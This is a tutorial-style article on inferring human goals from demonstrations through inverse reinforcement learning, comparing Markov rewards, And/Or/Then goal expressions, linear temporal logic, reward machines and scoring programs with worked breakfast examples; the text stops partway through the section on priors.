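# Inferring goals with alternatives, parts and order from human demonstrations

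## What inverse reinforcement learning assumes about goals, and where this fails

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number the learner receives for each action, and a program searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In IRL the reward is unknown, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states the task as recovering a reward function from expert demonstrations, each a sequence of states and actions. A robot can then use that function to learn to act well. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell, who posed the problem in a 2000 paper, had two uses in mind: modelling how humans and animals learn, and supplying a reward function for a machine that has to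 act in some domain.

Without further assumptions, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has no unique answer, because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, explains all behaviour, since it makes every action equally good. Every IRL method therefore makes assumptions about what goals look like and how people pursue them. The common assumptions work well when a person wants to reach a particular place, but poorly when a person wants to have breakfast.

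### From a path to a goal

IRL methods usually model the world of the demonstrator, the person showing the behaviour, as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the demonstrator got there.

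A demonstrator moves around a kitchen floor that is a grid of three rows and four columns. The state is the square she stands on. Tea is in the top right corner and coffee is in the bottom right corner. She starts in the middle row, second square from the left, and can step up, down, left or right. Each step has a reward of −1. Each drink is three steps from her starting square.

If she never made a mistake, a single step away from the tea would rule the tea out. Real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, so most models let her pick a worse option now and then. The usual rule is the softmax:

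P(option) ∝ exp(U(option) / τ)

Here U is the option's utility, which is the reward it leads to minus its cost, and τ (tau) is the rationality parameter. The demonstrator nearly always takes the best option when τ is near zero, and chooses almost at random when τ is large. Some authors write β for 1/τ, so a high β means a careful demonstrator.

Suppose she wants coffee and τ is 1. A first step right or down keeps her on a shortest path, with a total cost of 3. A first step left or up brings the total to 5. The reward for the coffee is the same in every case and cancels out. Since exp(−3) is about 0.050 and exp(−5) about 0.007, she steps right or down with probability 0.44 each, and left or up with probability 0.06 each. If she wants tea, the probabilities for up and down are swapped.

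An observer who sees only her steps can now turn the calculation round with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last factor is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer sees any actions. The factor before it is the likelihood, the probability of the actions given that goal. Their product, scaled so that the probabilities of all goals sum to 1, is the posterior. Suppose each drink has a prior of one half. She first steps right, which has probability 0.44 under both goals, so the observer learns nothing about which drink she wants. She then steps down, which has probability 0.44 if she wants coffee and 0.06 if she wants tea, so the posterior for coffee rises to 0.88. If the observer had initially thought tea three times as probable as coffee, it would be 0.71. With equal priors and a τ of 4, it would be only 0.62, because a careless walker's steps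 reveal less about her goal.

The calculation compared only the two goals on its list, which is called the hypothesis space. A goal outside the hypothesis space gets no probability, however long the observed path is. The observer therefore cannot infer that she wants both drinks, because that goal is not on the list.

### Mazes and food trucks

Cognitive scientists have used the same calculation as a theory of how people infer one another's goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, towards one of three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. A wall stood in the way, and in some scenes it had a gap. When the dot went around the wall, viewers rated the goal directly beyond the gap as less likely than when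 the wall was solid. The calculation also gave that goal a lower probability, because going around is a needlessly long route to it only if there is a gap.

In the simplest version of the model, a goal is a single state of the environment, and the agent pursues it until it gets there. Baker and colleagues thought this too inflexible to describe the goals that people attribute to each other, so they also tried a model in which the goal can change along the way, one in which the agent may have a subgoal before its final goal, and a crude rule that uses only the latest move. In a second experiment, viewers saw a longer path and then judged which goal the agent had had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw complete paths to a single visible goal. Some of these paths kept bending through the same square. The viewers then judged which of two routes the agent would take from a new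 start. The correlations with people's ratings were as follows.

| Model | Goal judged during the path | Goal judged in retrospect | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed end state | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal allowed | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The single-state model comes last or nearly last in every experiment, and in the third it has no predictive value. In the first experiment it fitted best with τ at 2, while the models with changing goals and with subgoals fitted best at 0.5 and 0.4. Its τ was higher because it can account for a detour only as carelessness. A high fitted τ can therefore mean either that the demonstrator is careless or that the model's set of possible goals leaves out her real one. These correlations measure agreement with human observers, not accuracy about the demonstrator.

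Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, inferred beliefs as well as desires. In one scene, a hungry student leaves his office and sees the Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and returns to the Korean one. Observers concluded that he wanted the Mexican truck most and had hoped to find it behind the building, with Korean his second choice and Lebanese his last. Equating his goal with the end of his path would wrongly make Korean his first choice. The model's inference matches the observers' because it assumes the student sees only part of the campus, and it infers his beliefs and desires together. Over 73 such scenes, its estimates correlated at 0.91 with the desires that 16 participants attributed to the student, and at 0.78 with the beliefs.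 The estimates of a version in which the student always knew where the trucks were correlated at 0.72 for desires and not at all for beliefs.

Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, objected that such models allow a desire to be fulfilled only by reaching one physical state of the world. This describes the single-state model of 2009 exactly, but slightly understates what the others can represent. The subgoal model includes a simple order, first one goal and then another, and the food-truck model gives each truck its own utility, so the student can settle for Korean when Mexican is missing. But each utility belongs to one truck and stays fixed for the whole episode, so the model cannot represent a student who wants both a main course from one truck and a drink from another.

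### What a breakfast asks for

Velez-Ginorio and colleagues give the example of a person who wants either tea, or coffee and milk, and then a scone. She can get tea and then the scone, or she can get coffee and milk, in either order, and then the scone.

This wish has properties that a single end state lacks. She can fulfil it in several ways, so seeing her fetch tea on Monday does not show that coffee would have been wrong. It has logical structure, since coffee and milk belong together while tea stands alone, and temporal structure, since the scone comes last. The rewards also change as she goes. At first both tea and coffee attract her, but coffee loses its appeal once she has drunk the tea. Adding milk instead makes coffee rewarding, since she gets that reward only when she has both.

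Suppose an observer who can only represent goals as single end states watches her for a week. Every morning ends at the scone, so the observer infers that the scone is her goal and treats the trips to the drinks as detours. If the trip to the tea adds four steps and τ is 1, the softmax makes that route about 55 times less probable than the direct one each morning. Raising τ makes the detour less improbable, but the observer then describes her as wandering when she is following a firm routine. A robot that acted on the inferred goal would bring her a scone and nothing to drink.

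### One end state and Markov rewards are different limits

A method may consider only goals with one end state, or it may consider only Markov rewards, which depend on the current state and action and not on anything that happened earlier. The restriction to one end state is much tighter, so rewards in an MDP might describe such wishes even when a method limited to one end state cannot.

A Markov reward can express the goal "tea or coffee" by giving 10 for entering either drink's corner of the kitchen, as long as the episode then ends. A person who acts on this reward will walk to the nearer drink. If she prefers tea, the reward for tea can be 12. If the episode continues after the tea, the coffee still gives 10, so the reward favours drinking both.

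If milk replaces the tea and the state is still only the square she stands on, a Markov reward cannot express the goal "coffee and milk, in any order". Coffee alone should be worth nothing, so entering the coffee square must give no reward, and the same goes for milk. But then fetching both gives no reward either. A Markov reward also cannot make her best move depend on what she is carrying. On the square between the two corners, she should go up if she already has coffee and down if she already has milk. At most, the reward can make both moves equally good, and then walking back to the coffee she already has is as good as fetching the milk.

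A Markov reward fails to capture order for the same reason. In "tea, then a scone", the scone should be rewarded only after the tea, but a Markov reward is the same for it before and after. Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, can encourage her to fetch the item with the higher reward first, but she is still rewarded for a scone on its own. However, if the only way to the scone leads past the tea, a plain reward for the scone produces the right sequence, so a demonstration in that kitchen cannot show whether she cared about the tea.

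Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved more generally that no Markov reward can express some tasks, whether the task is a set of acceptable policies (a policy being a rule that gives an action for every state), a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. One of their examples is an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable: always up, always down, always left and always right. Any Markov reward that makes all four optimal also makes every direction optimal in every square, so policies that zigzag become optimal too. A Markov reward can easily express "or" between places, but it cannot always express "or" between whole ways of behaving. Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random in environments with a handful of states, and in nearly every condition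 they tried, some of the sets could not be expressed.

A result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) seems to imply the opposite. Any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some Markov reward. This is a problem for IRL because a method limited to Markov rewards can find one that fits any demonstrator who is consistent in this way, whatever she really wanted, and the good fit gives no sign that anything is missing. Skalse and Abate therefore set a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones that a learner is likely to end up with. Under this test, an aim that combines several rewards reduces to a single Markov reward only if it amounts to a weighted sum of them. Wanting coffee with milk is not a weighted sum, and is closer to one of their counterexamples, an agent that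 cares about whichever of two rewards it has less of, and whose best choice depends on how much of each it has already collected.

### Adding memory to the state

A standard reply is that whether a reward is Markov depends on what the state records. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2019) describe a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, the reward depends on history. If the state also records open requests, it no longer does.

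The same approach works for the kitchen. The state becomes her square plus two yes-or-no entries, "has coffee" and "has milk". The reward can then be 10 for the step that makes both entries yes, and 0 for every other step. On the square between the corners, her state now depends on what she carries, so her best move can too. Planning researchers have long automated this construction. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, describe methods that start from a reward written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, and translate the problem into an equivalent MDP. *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2012) calls the enlarged states "expanded states", which carry just enough extra information to make the reward independent of history.

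So a method that infers Markov rewards could in principle recover the whole breakfast goal, given a state that records the relevant past events. How hard it is to define that state depends on whether anyone knows in advance which events are relevant. A designer giving a robot a task knows this because she knows the task, so she only has to add states (how many depends on the language in which she writes the goal). An observer doing IRL has to infer which past events matter, and if he chooses to record coffee and milk, he has already assumed part of the answer. He could record everything that has happened, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and for this reason Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards over arbitrary histories are a reasonable target for learning.

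The last option is to learn the memory. Gaon and Brafman do this by combining reinforcement learning with algorithms that learn automata, machines with a few internal states that can track progress through a task. Their learner receives rewards, however, and an IRL learner observes none. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) work from behaviour alone. They replace a hand-picked window of past steps with a small recurrent network, which uses the history so far to assign a probability to each of several intentions, each with its own reward. On a gridworld, a mouse in a labyrinth and robot manipulation data, this predicted unseen behaviour better than the methods they compared it with. But predicting more accurately when someone switches from coffee to milk does not show whether she needed both.

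*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) infers the memory a task requires, and which features of the world drive it, without seeing rewards or labels. It distinguishes memory that an agent needs because it cannot see everything, like the student at the food trucks, from memory that the task requires even if the agent sees everything, as in the breakfast example. The method requires a discrete world and the demonstrator's policy, meaning the probabilities of her actions after each history up to some length, but a real observer sees only a limited number of mornings.

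## Choosing a language in which goals are written

An observer can only compare goals he can write down, so his choice of notation sets the hypothesis space. Four notations recur in the literature: expressions built from And, Or and Then; linear temporal logic (LTL); reward machines; and short computer programs that score what happened. All four can express the breakfast goal, but they differ in which other goals they can express, how many rival goals the observer has to consider, and what "and", "or" and "then" mean.

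### And, Or and Then

Velez-Ginorio (2021), in *Compositional desires as compositional programs*, defines a small language called Act. Its simplest expressions name one object, such as Tea. Or(x, y) expresses a choice and Then(x, y) an order, and x and y can themselves be expressions of any size. Each expression has one or more intentions, an intention being one ordered sequence of subgoals that fulfils the goal. Three rules determine them:

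- A single object has one intention, the sequence that contains only that object.
- Or(x, y) has all the intentions of x and all the intentions of y.
- Then(x, y) has every sequence that starts with an intention of x and continues with an intention of y.

And(x, y) is short for Or(Then(x, y), Then(y, x)), which means doing all of x and then all of y, or the other way round.

The breakfast goal is Then(Or(Tea, And(Coffee, Milk)), Scone). To find its intentions, start with the innermost part. And(Coffee, Milk) has two, one for each order. Or adds tea as a third. Then puts a scone at the end of each, and since Scone has only one intention, the total stays at three:

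- tea, scone
- coffee, milk, scone
- milk, coffee, scone

The rules also let us count the sequences without listing them. Or adds the counts of its two parts, Then multiplies them, and And doubles their product. Here the count is (1 + 2 × 1 × 1) × 1 = 3. The method overcounts if the same sequence turns up twice.

Velez-Ginorio calls the language compositional because anyone who knows the intentions of the parts can work out those of the whole. The same is not true of the movements that carry out a goal. Suppose someone in the bottom left corner of a room wants an object in the top left corner, then one in the top right. She walks up and then across. If she wanted only the object in the top right, she would walk diagonally to it, and that route is not part of the one she takes.

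### Linear temporal logic

LTL is a form of temporal logic. Its building blocks are propositions, yes-or-no features of the world such as "she is picking up tea". Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, list the usual connectives (not, and, or, implies) and four operators about time:

- "next a": a is true at the next step.
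- "always a": a is true from now on.
- "eventually a": a is true now or at some later step.
- "a until b": b becomes true at some point, and a is true at every step before that.

A formula is either true or false of a whole trajectory, so it is a specification: it sorts trajectories into those that fulfil the task and those that do not. The breakfast goal can be written with one line for each intention:

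```
   eventually (tea and eventually scone)
or eventually (coffee and eventually (milk and eventually scone))
or eventually (milk and eventually (coffee and eventually scone))
```

Operators that refer to the past make the formula shorter. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) uses "once a", which means that a has been true at least once so far. The breakfast goal can then be written as "eventually (scone and (once tea or (once coffee and once milk)))", without listing the two orders of coffee and milk.

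LTL also has "not", which Act lacks. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues study a task in which a robot must reach a charging tile without ever touching lava and, if it has stepped in water, must visit a drying tile before it charges. In LTL, the lava rule can be written as "always not lava". Act can't express this rule because it can list things to fetch but not things to avoid.

### Reward machines

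A reward machine is a diagram of states and arrows that tracks progress through a task. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it by a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of final states, a rule for moving between states, and a rule for giving rewards. A separate labelling function determines which propositions are true at each step in the environment. The machine then follows the arrow that matches those propositions and gives that arrow's reward.

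The breakfast machine has four working states and a final one. The table shows where each item leads.

| Current state | Tea | Coffee | Milk | Scone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Drink ready | Has coffee | Has milk | No change |
| Has coffee | Drink ready | No change | Drink ready | No change |
| Has milk | Drink ready | Drink ready | No change | No change |
| Drink ready | No change | No change | No change | Finished, reward 1 |

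Every other arrow gives a reward of 0. The machine's state provides the added memory that the coffee-and-milk reward needed, so the reward is Markov with respect to her position and that state together.

A reward machine with a single state can give any Markov reward. Machines with more states can handle sequences, loops and conditions, but the number of states is finite, so they cannot count without limit. For example, no reward machine can give a reward according to the total number of times she has visited the kitchen.

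### Programs that score trajectories

A program can read the whole trajectory and return a number. This one, in the language Python, takes the list of items in the order she fetched them:

```
def score(items):
    have = set()
    for item in items:
        have.add(item)
        drink = "tea" in have or {"coffee", "milk"} <= have
        if item == "scone" and drink:
            return 1
    return 0
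```

The fifth line checks whether she has tea, or both coffee and milk. The program returns 1 on exactly the mornings when the reward machine outputs 1 and the LTL formula is true. Its author could just as easily have it count kitchen visits, subtract something for each step, or return 12 for tea and 10 for coffee. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of stating an objective, including arbitrary functions from trajectories to numbers. They warn that such functions are generally intractable to optimise, so a machine that can score a breakfast may still be unable to plan one that scores well.

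### One sentence, several goals

Suppose someone wants to toast bread and then butter it, and also to make tea. In Act, this goal seems to be written And(Then(Toast, Butter), Tea). Because And means all of one part and then all of the other, the expression has only two intentions, (toast, butter, tea) and (tea, toast, butter). Most people make the tea while the bread is in the toaster, but the expression leaves out this kind of interleaving, or mixing the steps of two tasks. The LTL formula "eventually (toast and eventually butter) and eventually tea" is true of those two orders and also of (toast, tea, butter).

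An observer who uses Act and watches her make toast, then tea, then butter the toast will look for an expression whose intentions include this order. Then(And(Toast, Tea), Butter) does, but it also requires the tea to come before the butter, which she doesn't care about. Act can express what she wants as Or(Then(And(Toast, Tea), Butter), Then(Then(Toast, Butter), Tea)), but this expression is longer, and Velez-Ginorio gives longer expressions a lower prior.

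The same definition leaves out some orders when there are three unordered items. If she needs bread, milk and eggs, there are six possible orders, but And(And(Bread, Milk), Eggs) covers only four, because the eggs can never come in the middle. Grouping the milk with the eggs instead keeps the bread out of the middle. Anyone who translates "bread and milk and eggs" into nested Ands should therefore list the resulting intentions to check that none are missing.

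"Or" also differs between Act and LTL. In Act, Or(Tea, Coffee) has two intentions, tea alone and coffee alone. The LTL formula "eventually tea or eventually coffee" is also true of a morning on which she has both, so a robot that brings both drinks meets the specification. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues treat a specification as the set of trajectories that fulfil it, so "or" is the union of two sets, including any trajectory in both. One has to add "and not (eventually tea and eventually coffee)" to exclude this case in LTL, and write Or(Or(Tea, Coffee), And(Tea, Coffee)) to allow it in Act.

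The word "then" leaves open whether a scone before the tea spoils the breakfast. The LTL formula for breakfast is true of scone, tea, scone, because a scone follows the tea. If an early scone should spoil the breakfast, a stricter formula for the tea option is "(not scone) until tea" and "eventually scone". In the reward machine, an early scone would lead to a dead end instead of leaving the state unchanged.

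None of these readings is the correct one. The goal "a and b" may allow different histories in different papers, so a reader should check which histories it allows in each paper before comparing their results.

### What a Markov reward cannot express

The usual alternative to all these languages is a Markov reward on the state as given. Abel and colleagues prove its limits for all three of their kinds of task (sets of acceptable policies, rankings of policies and rankings of trajectories) with one example that has two states and two actions. To express a set of acceptable policies, a reward must make all of them optimal and every other policy worse. (In a looser version, the acceptable policies may earn different amounts as long as each is near-optimal and beats every unacceptable one.)

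A domestic version of the example goes as follows. A woman has one drink every morning and one every afternoon, and each can be tea or coffee. She wants one of each per day and does not mind which comes first. The state is only the time of day. Write M(tea) and M(coffee) for the morning rewards, A(tea) and A(coffee) for the afternoon rewards, and γ for the discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the afternoon reward. Every day is the same, so it is enough to compare single days:

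- Tea then coffee must beat tea then tea, so M(tea) + γA(coffee) > M(tea) + γA(tea). Hence A(coffee) > A(tea).
- Coffee then tea must beat coffee then coffee, so M(coffee) + γA(tea) > M(coffee) + γA(coffee). Hence A(tea) > A(coffee).

Both cannot hold, so no Markov reward expresses her wish, even in the looser sense. Changing the discount does not help.

The looser sense has a drawback in a similar task. Suppose she only wants tea at least once a day, so the only unacceptable policy is coffee twice. No Markov reward makes the other three policies equal to each other and better than coffee twice. A reward of 1 for each tea and 0 for each coffee ranks coffee twice last, but it also ranks two teas above one. A robot with this reward would keep serving tea to someone who had asked for it only once.

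Abel and colleagues turn such inequalities into a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Solving it takes polynomial time and either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them. This matters for inference because an observer usually infers a goal to use it in another environment.

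Some of their counterexamples matter more than others. One, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also discusses, is a preference between two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. These policies produce the same behaviour, so no score based on what happens could separate them, however much memory it had. The example with the two drinks is a more serious limit, because the days the score has to distinguish are different.

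Skalse and Abate look at three families of task, one of which is tasks with several objectives. Except in degenerate cases, their weighted-sum condition excludes strict priorities (maximise health, and consider taste only to break ties) and thresholds (maximise taste, provided health stays above some level).

Another family of tasks involves attitudes to risk. Many people would rather have 5 units of reward for certain than a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this with a curve that flattens out, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward cannot generally produce such a curve. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same way, then the total from one is the total from the other, rescaled and shifted by a constant. They mention an exception for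 environments shaped like a tree, where no path rejoins another and the current state therefore reveals the whole history.

Their last family is what they call modal tasks, which depend on what could happen as well as on what does. One example is "always be able to return to the start", which an agent can obey without ever going back. In any one known environment, an ordinary reward can express this task by penalizing every state from which the agent cannot return. But someone has to work out those states again for each new environment. Switching to LTL does not solve the problem, because an LTL formula also concerns only what actually occurs.

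### How much memory repairs

Adding memory to the state avoids some of these limits. According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, the results of Abel and colleagues concern rewards that are Markov with respect to the environment's own state space. If the state also records the morning's drink, a simple reward can express the goal of the woman who wants one tea and one coffee. She gets a reward of 1 if her afternoon drink differs from her morning one.

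Memory also helps with risk. In an episode without discounting, the state can include the total reward so far, and the new reward at each step can be the increase in the flattened value of that total. These new rewards then add up to the flattened value of the final total.

It does not help with every task that has several objectives. A parent with one biscuit and two children may want to maximise the smaller of the two children's chances of getting it. Giving it to either child makes the smaller chance 0, while choosing at random makes it one half. A score on outcomes can never rank the random choice above both gifts, because the random choice's expected score is halfway between theirs. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) instead uses several Markov rewards at once. Its main positive result is that, for any set of deterministic policies, some combination of Markov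 rewards can characterise that set. For the two drinks, one reward could count teas and another coffees, and a policy would be acceptable if it scored on both. The paper gives no algorithm for checking which combinations work.

Where memory works, the amount required depends on the goal. If the goal is to collect k items in any order, the memory must record which items she already has, but not the order in which she collected them. There are 2^k possible sets of items. For coffee and milk, these are neither, coffee only, milk only and both.

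No machine can use the same state for two of these sets. For any two different sets, some item is in one but not in the other. If she now fetches everything except that item, she will be finished in one case but not in the other, so the machine must have been in different states beforehand.

The number is "up to" 2^k because an order or an alternative reduces it. Ten items in a fixed order need only 11 states, one for each stage, while ten items in any order need 1,024. On a kitchen floor of 12 squares, tracking ten items in any order raises the number of states from 12 to 12,288. Listing intentions would take even more entries, since ten items can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. An LTL formula for the same goal needs only ten clauses of the form "eventually item", but a planner that uses it still has to keep track of the 1,024 sets of items.

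### Degrees of preference and speed

A specification sorts trajectories into successes and failures, and in doing so it loses two things that an ordinary reward expresses easily.

A goal language of alternatives, parts and order cannot express how much better one success is than another. "Tea or coffee" describes both a woman who takes whichever is nearer and one who would cross the house for tea and drinks coffee only when the tea has run out. The language also cannot express "as fast as possible", because a breakfast after three steps and one after 300 both count as successes.

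Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede the point about speed but suggest a way round it. In a race where every step carries some chance of losing, an agent that only wants to win will run as fast as it can. The same would hold at breakfast if each step carried a 1% chance that someone else finished the milk. A three-step route would then succeed with probability 0.97 and a 30-step route with probability 0.74. This works only if delay is risky. If someone hurries simply because she dislikes walking, describing her preference requires a penalty for each step.

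Any of the four languages can include weights and penalties. In Act, the agent chooses between intentions with the softmax. Suppose tea adds 12 to her utility and coffee adds 10, each step subtracts 1, and τ is 1. If the tea is five steps away and the coffee two, their utilities are 7 and 8, and she chooses coffee with probability 0.73. If the tea is three steps away instead, its utility is 9, and she chooses tea with probability 0.73. Her preference for tea offsets exactly two extra steps. In a reward machine, the same weights can go on the arrows, but the machine for breakfast would need separate "drink ready" states for tea and coffee to give the drink's reward only once the scone arrives.

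When goals are written with weights, the observer has more to infer and can make mistakes that show up only later. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues fitted a Markov reward to demonstrations of a robot that recharged and avoided lava, and in the original grid the best path under that reward did the same. When they removed one charging tile and kept the same reward and discount, the best path ran through the lava. The demonstrations had shown that lava was bad, but not how bad it was compared with a longer walk. The goal "always not lava" doesn't require that comparison. This is one constructed example, and a larger penalty or a different discount would have fixed it, but only if somebody had noticed the problem.

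Subramani and colleagues found that trade-offs of this kind are common among the 17 formalisms they compared. For example, reward machines and LTL can each express tasks that the other cannot. An LTL objective ranks policies by their probability of success, while a reward machine ranks them by discounted reward, which favours speed even when the task doesn't call for it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a certain breakfast after ten steps is worth 0.35, while an 80% chance of breakfast after two steps is worth 0.65. The reward machine therefore ranks the quicker, riskier policy higher, whereas LTL ranks the certain breakfast higher. A discount factor closer to 1 would reverse the reward machine's ranking here, but if the certain breakfast were delayed long enough, the riskier policy would rank higher again. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both the most expressive and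 easy to optimise with current techniques.

### Whether one number is enough

Writing goals as weights assumes that a single scale can measure everything a person cares about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that human preferences often do not fit on a single scale. People have values that they cannot trade against each other at a fixed rate, so they sometimes prefer neither of two options even though the two are not equally good.

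Philosophers test for this by slightly improving one option. A woman can spend Sunday with her mother or go hiking with an old friend, and she prefers neither. Then the forecast improves, which makes the hike slightly better. If the options had been exactly equal, she would now prefer the hike, but often people in such cases still prefer neither. No assignment of numbers fits this pattern. If neither of the original options has the higher number, their numbers are equal, so the improved hike must have a higher number than the day with her mother.

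Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the usual defence of utility, that a rational person must be able to compare any two options, and cite arguments that rational agents need not maximise expected utility. They also object that a number leaves out the content of a value. A utility number can show that she chose her mother, but not whether she did so out of love, duty or guilt, and a machine acting for her in a new situation may need that information.

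The objection about comparison applies to logic as well as to rewards. Subramani and colleagues argue that all 17 of their formalisms, including LTL, produce a complete ranking of policies, meaning that for any two policies, either one ranks higher or they are tied. Under LTL, the two Sundays would be tied if she were sure to manage either one, but she does not report a tie.

The mathematics of reward does not answer it either. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* belongs to a line of work that derives rewards from the classic axioms of expected utility plus a further condition about time, and one of those axioms is the point in dispute, that any two options can be compared. A better answer keeps scalar rewards but uses several of them. One function gives the day with her mother a higher score than the hike, another does the reverse, and both score the better hike above the ordinary one. An option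 counts as better only if every function in the set gives it a higher score. This reproduces her preferences exactly, and each function can still have its own weights, penalties and memory.

A Bayesian observer already has a distribution over possible reward functions, but he normally assumes that one of them is true and expects more data to reveal it. If a person's preferences are incomplete, more data will not single out one reward function, and averaging the functions would impose a comparison that she has not made. A machine acting for her should then ask her or leave the choice open. One number is enough for tea and coffee, where most people will happily walk a few extra steps for the drink they like better, but relying on one number is riskier when a machine infers how someone wants to spend her Sundays.

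### Picking a language for a small problem

Whichever language the observer chooses, someone has to decide what it can refer to. In Act, that means a list of objects and their locations. In LTL and reward machines, it means a set of propositions and a labelling function that detects which of them are true. If nobody included milk, the hypothesis space contains no goal that involves milk. Algorithms can learn reward machines from demonstrations, but most still rely on propositions that a person supplied.

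The size of the hypothesis space matters as much as its contents. With n objects, an Act expression with m places for objects can take n^m × 3^(m−1) × C forms, where 3 is the number of operators and C is the number of ways to place the brackets. The breakfast expression has four objects and four places, which gives 256 × 27 × 5 = 34,560 forms. Many of these are equivalent, and a computer can check them all. A reward machine with four working states and a final one has 16 arrows, one for each of the four items from each working state. Each arrow can lead to any of the five states, so there are 5^16, or about 150 billion, ways to draw the machine, not counting the choice of rewards. LTL can pick out any set of short histories. With four items and only three fetches, there are 64 histories and 2^64 sets of them, or about 18 billion billion.

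A sensible default is the smallest language that contains every goal the observer considers plausible. The observer can check it by hand against a few histories that should count as achieving the goal and a few that should not. Goals written in a small language can also be translated into a larger one later. For example, each intention in Act becomes a line of LTL, and software can translate many kinds of formulas into reward machines.

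| Language | What it can express | Who supplies the propositions | How fast the hypothesis space grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| And/Or/Then | Choices, orders and simple combinations of objects; no prohibitions; degrees of preference only with added weights | The observer lists the objects and their locations | Exponentially with the number of objects in the expression; small goals can be listed in full |
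| LTL | Order, interleaving, prohibitions and standing conditions; success or failure only | A designer chooses them and writes the labelling function | Exponentially with the length of the formula; the sets of histories it can pick out grow doubly exponentially with the length of the history |
| Reward machine | Sequences, loops, conditions and graded rewards; no unlimited counting | As for LTL; some methods learn the machine, and a few also learn which features matter | Faster than exponentially with the number of states; k unordered subgoals need up to 2^k of them |
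| Scoring program | Any computable score of a trajectory, including counts, speed and weights | The programmer decides what the program can read | Exponentially with the length of the program and without an upper limit, so observers search by sampling or let a language model propose candidates |

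## Inferring a goal built from and, or and then

After choosing a language for goals, the observer still needs a method for inferring a goal from a path. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues developed one for And, Or and Then in 2017, and Velez-Ginorio restated it in terms of Act in 2021. Both versions describe how a goal produces movement, then use Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the movement.

### From a goal to a path

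The description starts with a grammar, a set of rules for building expressions. Some rules put an object in an empty slot. Others put an operator there, which opens two new slots. Building "(A or B) then C" takes five rules. The first puts Then in the starting slot, the second puts Or in the left-hand slot Then opens, and the other three put A, B and C in the remaining slots. "A or B" takes three rules, and "A" takes one. The length of a goal d, written O(d), is the number of rules used to build it.

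The demonstrator chooses one of the expression's intentions, i, with softmax probability P(i | d). The utility of an intention is the reward for fulfilling the goal minus a penalty for walking to each subgoal in turn. If every intention brings the same reward, only the penalties matter. Suppose the breakfast goal takes 7 steps if she fetches tea, 9 if she fetches coffee and then milk, and 10 if she fetches milk and then coffee. If τ = 1, she chooses tea with probability 0.84, coffee first with 0.11 and milk first with 0.04.

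An MDP models how she acts on the intention. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) describes the usual calculation. Value iteration works out how good each action is in each state, assuming that she acts as well as possible afterwards. On a grid where each step has a penalty of 1, this means finding each square's distance to the object. The object's own square gets 0, every other square gets 1 more than its lowest-numbered neighbour, and the algorithm repeats this until the numbers stop changing. A softmax over the available moves gives the probability of each move, and multiplying the probabilities along the path gives P(a | i), the probability of the observed actions a given the intention i.

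The observer needs only one MDP per object, because each MDP's solution covers every starting square. For "tea, scone", he uses the tea solution until she reaches the tea, then the scone solution from there.

He cannot see which intention she chose, so he adds up the possibilities:

P(a | d) = Σ P(a | i) P(i | d)

The two factors account for two kinds of inefficiency. She may choose an intention that takes a lot of effort to carry out, or she may choose an easy one and take a roundabout route. Velez-Ginorio uses a single τ for both, which keeps the model simple but does not fit well someone who picks her errands carefully and then takes roundabout routes between them.

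### From a path back to a goal

To apply Bayes' rule, the observer also needs a prior. In Velez-Ginorio's version it is

P(d) = λ exp(−λ O(d))

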